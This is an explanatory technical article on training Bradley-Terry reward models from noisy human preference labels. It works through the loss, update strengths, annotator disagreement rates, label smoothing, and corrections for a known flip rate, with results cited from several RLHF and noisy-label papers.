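# Label smoothing, margins and weights in Bradley-Terry reward-model training with noisy preference labels

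## The Bradley-Terry loss and what wrong labels do to it

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models toward qualities such as helpfulness, which people can easily recognise but cannot write down as a formula. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual training loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

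Many of the recorded choices are wrong or could easily have gone the other way. Label smoothing, margins, pair weights and temperatures are small changes to the loss, and each alters how far one recorded choice can move the scores. Researchers have tried all four, partly hoping to make reward models less sensitive to noisy labels.

### Where preference pairs come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This last step, policy training, uses the reward model's scores rather than the annotators' judgements, so any error in the scores becomes part of the training target. The reward model is usually a language model with a small added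 linear layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes preference data that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. The workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one or, in sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They could also indicate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as equal, binary labels. They gathered about 162,000 comparisons in all, and the public version of the data is called HH-RLHF.

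For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

### From strengths to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at

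P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A response with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons out of four. Since a network's output can be any real number, the standard treatment writes p_i = exp(r_i), where r_i is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_i) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function. For a preference pair, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one is the reward gap, Δ, and the model's probability for the recorded label is σ(Δ). Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the network weights that make the recorded labels jointly most probable. That amounts to minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

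ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

This plain loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores before policy training so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

Because each response has a single score, the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C, at a gap of 2, 88% of the time. No set of scores can produce 73%, 73% and 95% for these pairs. Scores also can't represent a cycle. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70 to 30, the gaps around the loop must still sum to zero, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

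This constraint makes sparse data usable, because a comparison of A with B also gives information about how A compares with C. It also means that a wrong label affects more than its own pair. If someone wrongly marks B above A, the fit also lowers A's score relative to C and every other response. In a large network, the wrong label also affects the scores of responses that resemble A.

Bai and colleagues tested the formula on held-out comparisons by checking whether the share of labels agreeing with the reward model followed σ(Δ) as the gap Δ grew. The match was very close for a model trained only on helpfulness data. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that labels agreed with it a little more often than its gaps implied. This check measures how well the scores predict the crowd workers' choices, including their errors, but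 not whether those choices were right.

### How hard each pair pushes

A training step changes the network's weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. Differentiating the plain loss gives

dℓ/dΔ = −exp(−Δ) / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = −σ(−Δ).

The update strength, meaning how hard a step pushes the gap toward the recorded label, is the negative of this slope. It equals σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label.

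| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the recorded label, σ(Δ) | Plain loss | Update strength, σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The pairs whose labels most contradict the current scores produce the largest updates. If the model has correctly learned a score gap of 4, another correct label of the same kind produces an update of strength 0.018. A reversed label enters the loss at Δ = −4 and produces an update of strength 0.982 in the wrong direction, so it takes about 55 such correct labels to offset it. The update strength never exceeds 1, so a reversed label at Δ = −40 does hardly more harm per step than one at Δ = −4.

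When a label strongly contradicts the model early in training, the label is usually right and the model wrong, so a large update is useful. Later in training, a growing share of these contradicting labels are mistakes, but the plain loss treats them the same as correct labels.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give real pairs from HH-RLHF with the average gap that ten reward models assigned to each. A pair about how to study for a test, which they class as mislabelled, has an average gap of −5.86, so its update strength is 0.997. A pair of nearly interchangeable questions about a running routine has a gap of 0.0027 and an update strength of 0.499. A pair that prefers a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a reply that supplies one has a gap of 9.16 and an update strength of 0.0001. All ten models had trained on HH-RLHF,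 so the mislabelled pair had been producing updates at almost full strength, but the rest of the data outweighed them.

A model can still learn to fit a wrong label. The update strength shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so a single pair with a hard label (one that states with full certainty which response is better) has no finite best gap. The loss is lower at a gap of 8 than at 4, and lower still at 80. Other data or an early end to training keeps the gap down. Without enough of either, the model can overfit. When Wang and colleagues trained on only the tenth of the pairs with the largest average gaps, the training loss fell quickly to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Those labels were mostly right, but a network with enough capacity and enough passes over the data can memorise a wrong label in the same way, driving its loss toward zero.

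Developers therefore keep training short. Lambert describes one pass over the data as the most common practice, and Bai and colleagues typically did the same. Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could overfit in even one pass when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings together, because each response then appeared in as many as eight separate updates. They stopped the overfitting by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

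### Three reasons why labels disagree

Some disagreement between annotators is the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model already assumes. Under the model, a response that is better by a gap of 1 should lose 27% of its comparisons, so an annotator who records one of those losses has not made an error. If many people label the same pair and a share s of them prefer A, the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel when σ(Δ) = s, or Δ = log(s/(1−s)). For s = 0.73, that gap is about 1. The conflicting labels keep the best gap finite and put it at the correct value. This kind of disagreement therefore needs enough labels to estimate s accurately, but no correction.

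Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias isolated this kind of noise in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They used the scores of an existing reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true preferences, and call these scores the gold reward. For each of 1,000 prompts they sampled 600 responses and formed 300 pairs, for a total of 300,000 pairs. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher gold reward always won. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. They then trained small reward models with the plain loss on between 600 and 300,000 pairs, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward that its picks reached.

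With noiseless labels, this peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of pairs, with an R² of 0.989 to 0.992 for the models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. With a third of the labels changed, the same curve fitted both models with an R² of 0.947 to 0.963. The peak still grew with M on noisy labels, but the exact shape of that growth is uncertain because a plain log M fitted the smaller model about equally well.

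A good fit describes the shape of a curve, not its height, so these figures do not mean that the noise was harmless. Aouad and colleagues hypothesise that noisy labels require more comparisons before the noise averages out. Their proof shows how this can happen in an idealised case where each response is ranked by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As comparisons accumulate, each share settles near its expected value, and only responses of almost equal quality remain in the wrong order. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one pair, so any averaging must have happened across similar responses, through the network's generalisation. The conditions also favoured the plain loss, because the noise followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and none of the labels came from humans.

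Careless mistakes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that reversals are very rare on obvious pairs. A tired annotator is as likely to click the wrong button on an obvious pair as on a close one. Random mistakes pull all preference probabilities toward one half, and each wrong label produces the largest gradient where the right answer is clearest. Mistakes that annotators share are worse, because more data reinforces them. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on a million such choices will give much higher rewards to responses with dead links.

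Annotators also differ in their preferences. Suppose half of them see a score gap of 2 between A and B and another gap of 2 between B and C, while the other half have no preference. In the pooled labels, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. These rates correspond to gaps of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05. The first two add up to 1.60, not 1.05, so no single score per response can reproduce all three rates, however many labels are collected. If half of the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half prefer B just as strongly, the fitted gap is zero, the same as if nobody had a preference.

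Ouyang and colleagues tested for such differences by splitting their annotators into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned was common to all the groups. But OpenAI had picked these contractors with a screening test and trained them on the same instructions, so they are a poor sample of chatbot users.

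### How much disagreement there is

Agreement rates are the most direct evidence of noise, and they are low. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Near-ties do not fully explain the low figure, because the pairs on which the workers expressed the weakest preference had already been discarded. However, the sample had only about 320 examples, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unusually hard because their reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

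Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier paper on summaries, reports 72% agreement among annotators in the training data and 73% among the researchers themselves.

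The flip rate is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the correct one. Estimating it from agreement requires assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently at the same rate, 72.6% agreement implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time, and Anthropic's 63% implies 25%. If instead the researchers were always right, the crowd workers' flip rate would be 37%.

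Annotators may disagree often even if they make few mistakes. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, nobody misclicks and everybody has the same tastes, yet two annotators drawing labels independently from the simulated probabilities would agree on only 55% to 66% of pairs, depending on how the close calls are spread. Real annotators mostly agreed more often than that, though on different data. An agreement rate of 63% or 73% is therefore compatible with many mistakes or almost none.

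The summary data contain better evidence, which suggests that much of the disagreement is not a lasting difference of taste. The OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, about 80% on the easiest, and about 95% on those they had discussed. Taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Neither result isolates mistakes, because a majority vote also reduces ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness, and people who discuss a case may give way to each other as well as correct each other.

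A newer approach is to detect suspicious labels automatically. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which mainly presents a denoising method, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab is an open-source library that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
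|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The bottom row probably overstates the label noise in SHP, since it would mean that the labels are barely better than chance. Pan and colleagues work with reward models that rate each response by itself, not with preference pairs. They apparently made each response a separate sample, because their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is close to twice the number of comparisons that Anthropic collected. But "chosen" in HH-RLHF only means better than one particular alternative. A good response that lost to a better one has a negative label, and a classifier that sees it alone will tend to predict a positive one, so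 Cleanlab will flag a correct label. Estimates near 50% are about what one would expect if it is hard to tell from a single response whether it won.

The low estimates are not much more reliable. The labels for PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback in this work come from ratings of single responses, which suit the method better, but a low figure shows only that a classifier can predict the labels. If an AI annotator consistently overrates long answers, the classifier can learn to overrate them too, and Cleanlab will not flag the errors. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples only as potentially noisy. For HH-RLHF, their 39% is close to the 37% of pairs on which Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers disagreed, but the two numbers measure different things, so the match is no reason to trust either as a flip rate.

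## Label smoothing at one fixed rate

With hard labels, a larger gap always lowers the plain loss on a pair. Label smoothing instead replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε for every pair, where ε is the smoothing rate. At ε = 0.1, the loss on a pair is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a 90% probability, even if the preference is clear.

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing for networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They argued that a network which gives full probability to every training label may generalise badly, and that it adapts slowly once its top score is far above the others. Their smoothed targets are the average result of replacing each label, with probability ε, with a class drawn at random. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduced the error rate on ImageNet, a standard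 set of labelled photographs, by about 0.2 percentage points.

A random draw sometimes returns the original class. With 1,000 classes this hardly matters, but with two it happens half the time, so the target is 1 − ε/2 rather than 1 − ε. Papers on reward models use both conventions, so a rate of 0.2 in one paper can give the same targets, 0.9 and 0.1, as a rate of 0.1 in another.

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that smoothing brought a network's confidence closer to its accuracy, reducing the average gap on ImageNet from 0.071 to 0.035. But smoothing also erased detail from the network's scores, which hurt a second network, the student, trained to copy them. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing made fewer errors than one trained with a different regulariser (0.59% against 0.67%), yet its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).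 A policy is also trained on another network's scores, so a similar loss of detail in a reward model could matter.

### A linear penalty on the gap

For a preference pair with reward gap Δ, the smoothed loss is

ℓ_ε(Δ) = −(1−ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

Since σ(−Δ) = exp(−Δ) σ(Δ), the last logarithm equals log σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting this gives

ℓ_ε(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

Smoothing is therefore the plain loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. Differentiating gives the update strength:

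−dℓ_ε/dΔ = σ(−Δ) − ε = (1−ε) − σ(Δ).

This is zero when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so each pair now has a finite best gap,

Δ* = log((1−ε)/ε),

which is 2.94 for ε = 0.05, 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that point, further training pushes the gap back down. The loss can't reach zero either: at ε = 0.1 its lowest value is 0.325.

| Reward gap Δ | Update strength, plain loss | Update strength, ε = 0.1 |
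|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 |

Smoothing subtracts the same amount from the prediction-error part of every pair's update, which *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes as a uniform reduction, but the proportional effect varies widely. The update shrinks by only a tenth when the model strongly favours the rejected response, but it falls to zero or reverses when the model already fits the label comfortably. At a gap of 4, the smoothed update is more than four times as large as the plain one, in the opposite direction. Wrong labels mostly fall among pairs where the model disagrees with the label, at least until the model memorises them, so smoothing limits overconfidence far more than it reduces the influence of wrong labels.

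### Smoothing adds noise to the labels

If a share s of annotators prefer A, the plain loss settles at σ(Δ) = s, but the smoothed loss settles at

σ(Δ) = (1−2ε)s + ε.

Smoothing at rate ε gives the same loss, on average, as randomly reversing a fraction ε of the labels and using the plain loss. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) points out this equivalence for classifiers in general, and it makes smoothing an odd remedy for noise. If A is clearly better than B but annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time, the plain loss settles at a 90% predicted preference for A and a reward gap of 2.20, which is already too small. Smoothing at ε = 0.1 lowers these to 82% and 1.52, whereas corrections for a known flip rate enlarge the gap.

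Smoothing also distorts disagreement that isn't caused by labeling errors. If only 73% of annotators prefer A because the two responses are close, the correct reward gap is about 1, and smoothing at 0.1 shrinks it to 0.78. The reward models of Bai and colleagues already matched their held-out labels well after about one pass over the data. Smoothing would tend to make such models under-confident.

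For any ε below 0.5, smoothing still gives the majority's choice in a single pair the higher score, but it changes the size of the gap. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, smoothing at 0.1 gives a best gap of 1.42 for each of these pairs and 2.05 for A against C. Before rounding, the two smaller gaps add up to 2.83 rather than 2.05, so no single score per response can satisfy all three.

### Why it can still help

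Smoothing should help mainly late in training. On the first pass over the data, it barely weakens the effect of a wrong label. On later passes, the network can memorise the label, and the plain loss then keeps widening the score gap in favour of the wrong response. With ε = 0.1, further training on the pair instead pulls any gap above 2.20 back toward that value. The wrong response still scores higher, but a smaller gap should need smaller weight changes, and so do less damage to the scores of other responses.

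Smoothing also helps correctly labeled pairs, because it keeps their gaps in a range where the loss still responds to a disturbance. Suppose a wrong label elsewhere lowers a correct pair's gap by 1. If the gap was 8, the gradient of the plain loss that restores it is only 0.0009. If smoothing had held the gap at 2.20, the gradient of the smoothed loss is 0.13. This is the preference-pair version of Szegedy and colleagues' argument that very large score differences make a network slow to adapt.

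Lukasik and colleagues tested smoothing on image classifiers after replacing 20% of the training labels with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the unsmoothed network reproduced the wrong label on 17.9% of the mislabelled training images and classified 39.9% of them correctly. Smoothing at a rate of 0.2 (in the random-draw convention) changed these figures to 8.3% and 53.0%. Accuracy on new images rose from 57.1% to 60.7% at a rate of 0.1. On ImageNet, smoothing raised accuracy only from 70.9% to 71.6% at best, while a method that models the label noise reached 73.4%.

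For linear classifiers, Lukasik and colleagues prove that the smoothing penalty is smallest when all the weights are zero, so smoothing acts much like weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. This would explain how smoothing can help with noisy labels even though it makes the targets noisier.

These results may not carry over to reward models. The CIFAR networks were trained for about 160 passes over 50,000 images, which is ample time to memorise them, whereas developers usually train a reward model for one pass. With 100 classes, random label errors are also spread over many wrong classes, while a wrong preference label always picks the only other response. Even for image classifiers, *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites later work in which smoothing flattened the predicted probabilities too much at high noise levels and could make the network less robust.

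But reward models can memorise their training data quickly. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its language models, describes a catastrophic collapse in reward-model performance on a second pass over the same data. On the HH-RLHF pairs with the strongest preferences, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that hard labels drove the training loss to zero and that soft labels improved performance significantly. Smoothing should therefore matter most when developers have little data or want to make several passes over it.

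### The GRAM experiments

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of the smoothing rate on preference data. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads an instruction, a prompt and two responses, then generates the token "A" or "B" to name the better response. To score a single response, it compares that response with a reference response in both orders and averages the response's two win probabilities.

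In the first stage of training, the model learns to write both responses from the prompt, without preference labels. In the second, it learns to predict the labels, with smoothing at ε = 0.1. Wang, Gan and colleagues used 400,000 samples from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets, and made one pass over them in each stage. They started from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

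Before predicting a token, the network computes a raw score for each possible answer, Z_a for "A" and Z_b for "B". When "A" is the recorded label, the smoothed loss is

−log σ(Z_a − Z_b) + ε(Z_a − Z_b).

This is the same formula as before, with Z_a − Z_b in place of the reward gap. Wang, Gan and colleagues call it a regularised Bradley-Terry loss. The model is less constrained, however, because the network computes Z_a and Z_b from both responses together. Its preferences don't have to fit one score per response and can form a cycle.

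They then varied ε for the 8-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models that differs from the training data, accuracy peaked at 85.1% with ε = 0.1 and was lower at both 0.01 and rates above 0.1. The paper describes the results on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback in two conflicting ways. In one description, accuracy rises until ε = 0.1, and in the other, it peaks at 71.9% with ε at about 0.01. The second fits their main results better, since the same model scored 70.4% at ε = 0.1. The 1.5-point difference is small for a test of 1,000 pairs, where each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone.

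The results for the 3-billion-parameter model separate smoothing from the first training stage:

| Model | Smoothing | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without first stage | None | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Without first stage | "Vanilla" | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Without first stage | GRAM version | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| With first stage | None | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| With first stage | "Vanilla" | 69.1% | 82.5% |
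| With first stage | GRAM version | 70.6% | 83.6% |

On RewardBench, GRAM's smoothing adds about 1.5 points whether or not the model has gone through the first stage, and the first stage adds more than 3. Wang, Gan and colleagues did not add wrong labels or measure which labels the models had memorised, so the gain from smoothing could come from general regularisation rather than resistance to noise.

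The paper does not explain how the "vanilla" version differs. That version probably spreads ε over the model's whole vocabulary instead of giving all of it to the other answer. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the wrong answer's target would be less than one in a million, and the best gap between "A" and "B" would be about 14 instead of 2.20. There would then be almost no smoothing between the two answers, which fits the smaller gains in the table.

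Wang, Gan and colleagues also used the 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). GPT-4 compared the policies' responses with those of a baseline system. The policy won 4.56% of comparisons before PPO training, 6.75% after training with the ordinary generative reward model, 8.82% with vanilla smoothing and 12.63% with full GRAM. With an adjustment for response length, smoothing still raised the win rate, from 5.80% to 7.94%.

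The improvement from vanilla smoothing is surprisingly large, since smoothing had raised RewardBench accuracy at this size only from 80.0% to 80.7% and had lowered accuracy on another test, HHH-Alignment, from 80.3% to 79.5%. The improvement may be large because these reward models return probabilities. If an overconfident model scores nearly every good response close to 1, the policy gains little reward from improving further, and smoothing could leave a larger gap between the scores of good and better responses. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it gives one result per reward model.

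Wang, Gan and colleagues say that smoothing has generally not helped language models much, and cite 2024 experiments in which it made some models worse. Most of that experience comes from training models to predict ordinary text, where smoothing gives probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. In a preference pair, smoothing gives probability only to the other response, which is often a reasonable choice. Results on ordinary text are also mixed. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), smoothing at 0.1 during supervised fine-tuning improved calibration on three benchmarks and preserved accuracy.

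### Other tests on preference data

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tests smoothing in a reward model for generated music. The model trained first on about 110,000 pairs labelled by an AI model, then on a few thousand labelled by people. Only the first stage used smoothing, with targets of 0.9 and 0.1. After both stages, the smoothed model predicted people's choices with 77.8% accuracy for musical quality and 74.0% for how well the music followed the prompt. Without smoothing, the figures were 75.2% and 71.0%, barely better than training on the human labels alone.

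The loss curves show that, without smoothing, the first-stage model became very confident in preferences that people did not share. Its loss on human-labelled pairs could exceed 1.2, compared with 0.693 for giving each response a 50% probability, while its accuracy changed much less. With smoothing, accuracy on the main test stayed near 75% from 2,000 to 20,000 training steps, so the choice of stopping point mattered less. On a second dataset, accuracy still began to fall after about 6,000 steps.

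The accuracy gains are modest evidence that label smoothing helps. They amount to 13 and 15 more correct answers on a test of 500 pairs, and people who relabelled the same pairs agreed with the original labels only about 75% of the time. The smoothed model also trained for 1.5 passes in the first stage, while the unsmoothed one trained until convergence, so the shorter run may explain part of the difference.

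Some published baselines need checking before they are used as evidence about smoothing. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) includes a smoothing baseline at ε = 0.1, but its printed formula has log σ(Δ) in both terms, where the second should have log σ(−Δ). Taken literally, the formula is the plain loss multiplied by 0.8, which no finite gap minimizes. This may be only a misprint.

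Label smoothing can also be used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO applies the plain loss to an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model gives to a response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. With smoothing, the method is called conservative DPO, or cDPO. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) explains that cDPO trains toward a fixed distance from the starting model. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 2.20, where the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times what they were under the starting model. Small changes at each token can add up to that over responses of several hundred tokens.

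In the DPO experiments of *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), cDPO beat plain DPO on six of eight scores, by at most 2 points, and tied or lost on the other two. A method that estimates a separate flip probability for each pair beat plain DPO on all eight, by 2 to 24 points. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu argue in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that methods with one global rate are weak because they treat every comparison alike and so cannot identify which labels are wrong.

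## Losses that use a known rate of wrong labels

Label smoothing doesn't account for how many labels are wrong. Developers who know or guess the flip rate ρ can build it into the loss to aim for the reward gaps that correct labels would have given. They can include the chance of a flip in the predicted probability of each label, or use an "unbiased" loss, which is label smoothing with a negative rate.

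### What random flips do to the gaps

Suppose that annotators prefer A to B with probability p, and that some accident then reverses each label with probability ρ, whatever the pair. The data show a label for A if the annotator preferred A and nothing went wrong, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. The probability of a recorded label for A is therefore

(1−ρ)p + ρ(1−p) = (1−2ρ)p + ρ.

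This is the smoothing formula with ρ in place of ε, so random flips affect the fit just as smoothing does. As long as ρ is below 0.5, the responses stay in the same order, but the gaps between their rewards shrink and are no longer additive.

When A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, reversing a tenth of the labels gives the same best gaps as smoothing at 0.1. These are 1.42 for each step and 2.05, rather than 4, between A and C. Two steps of 1.42 add up to 2.84, not 2.05, so the fit has to compromise. If each pair has the same number of labels, each step comes out at about 1.2 and the gap between A and C at about 2.4. The reward model then predicts that B beats C 77% of the time, when the recorded rate is 80% and the true rate is 88%.

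Smoothing these labels at 0.1 as well is like raising the flip rate to 0.18 rather than 0.2, because a second flip sometimes undoes the first. The best gaps fall again, to 1.07 for each step and 1.44 for the whole.

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps more than small ones. At ρ = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 keeps 79% of its size and a gap of 4 keeps only 51%, so the policy receives too little extra reward for the largest improvements. Developers can't fix this by multiplying all the scores by a constant before policy training, because that only corrects a uniform shrinkage.

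### Putting the error inside the likelihood

If the current reward gap is Δ, a correct label favours the recorded winner with probability σ(Δ), and a label that may have flipped does so with probability (1−ρ)σ(Δ) + ρσ(−Δ). Maximum-likelihood fitting then minimises

−log[(1−ρ)σ(Δ) + ρσ(−Δ)].

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips, and assumed a 10% chance that any answer was completely random. Half of random answers are right by luck, so this is a flip rate of 5%. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. They report that this and several other changes to the basic method helped in early experiments. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the same kind of learning, uses a similar assumption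 in its simulated teachers, which reverse a preference with a fixed probability.

The update strength of this loss is c − σ(Δ), where

c = (1−ρ)σ(Δ) / [(1−ρ)σ(Δ) + ρσ(−Δ)].

By Bayes' rule, c is the probability that the label is correct, given the current scores. In effect, the loss replaces each hard label with a soft one that changes with the scores. At ρ = 0.1 and a gap of −4, c is only 0.14, and the update strength is 0.124, compared with 0.982 for the plain loss. The update strength peaks at 0.5 when the gap is −1.10 and weakens as the gap becomes more negative. The loss on a single pair never exceeds −log ρ, which is 2.30 here.

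This directly addresses the reversed labels that dominate the updates late in training. However, the update is just as weak when the scores are wrong and the label is right, so the reward model corrects a confident mistake about eight times more slowly than under the plain loss. The loss is also no longer convex, so a poor starting point can leave training stuck in a poor solution. Memorisation is still possible, because no finite score gap minimises the loss on a single hard label.

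### An unbiased loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), took a different approach to classification with two classes. They looked for a modified loss whose average over the random flips equals the original loss on the correct label. With ℓ as the plain loss and one flip rate for both classes, it is

ℓ̃(Δ) = [(1−ρ)ℓ(Δ) − ρℓ(−Δ)] / (1−2ρ).

To check this, let Δ be the gap in favour of the response that the correct label names. The recorded label is correct with probability 1−ρ and costs ℓ̃(Δ). It is reversed with probability ρ and costs ℓ̃(−Δ). In the average of the two, the ℓ(−Δ) terms cancel and leave

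[(1−ρ)² − ρ²]ℓ(Δ) / (1−2ρ) = ℓ(Δ).

Natarajan and colleagues let each class have its own flip rate. One rate is usually enough for preference data, because the order in which a dataset lists the two responses is arbitrary.

Since ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, the formula simplifies to

ℓ̃(Δ) = ℓ(Δ) − [ρ/(1−2ρ)]Δ.

Smoothing adds εΔ to the plain loss, so the unbiased loss is smoothing with ε = −ρ/(1−2ρ). At ρ = 0.1, ε is −0.125, and the targets are 1.125 for the recorded winner and −0.125 for the loser, so they are no longer probabilities. The negative ε turns the penalty on the gap into a bonus, which keeps growing after the plain loss has shrunk to almost nothing. The total therefore has no lower bound. At ρ = 0.1, it is about −1 at a gap of 8 and −5 at a gap of 40. The loss is still convex because a linear term adds no curvature.

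| Update strength at ρ = ε = 0.1 | Δ = −4 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Smoothing | 0.882 | 0.4 | −0.082 |
| Error inside the likelihood | 0.124 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Unbiased loss | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.143 |

At a flip rate of ρ = 0.1, a label that contradicts a score gap of 4 produces a gradient nine times as large under the unbiased loss as under the likelihood correction, yet both losses lead to the same fitted gap. If the true gap is 4, there are 7.7 labels for the better response to every one against it. Under either correction, the gradient from a label against is 7.7 times as large as the gradient from a label in favour when the fitted gap is 4, so the gradients cancel there. Under the plain loss, it is 55 times as large, and the fitted gap falls to 2.05. The likelihood correction restores the balance mainly by shrinking the gradients from labels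 that contradict the scores, while the unbiased loss mainly enlarges the gradients from labels that agree with them.

The effects of wrong labels cancel only on average, and most preference pairs have a single label. If that label is wrong, the unbiased loss keeps pushing the gap in the wrong direction, because its update strength never falls below 0.125 at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.4, the update strength is between 2 and 3 at every gap. Correct and wrong labels then produce large opposing updates that nearly cancel, so learning the right preference requires many labels for each pair or a network that generalises well across similar pairs. A network that can memorise its data can lower the loss more easily by widening the gap in favour of every recorded label without limit.

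### The dispute over smoothing

Smoothing shrinks the gaps that both corrections enlarge, but it still improved accuracy in Lukasik and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels. Those experiments also compared smoothing with both corrections on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes. In these results, every method used a rate of 0.1 in the random-draw convention, half the true rate of replacement.

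| Loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.1% | 80.4% |
| Smoothing | 60.7% | 84.0% |
| Error inside the likelihood | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Unbiased | 53.9% | 77.2% |

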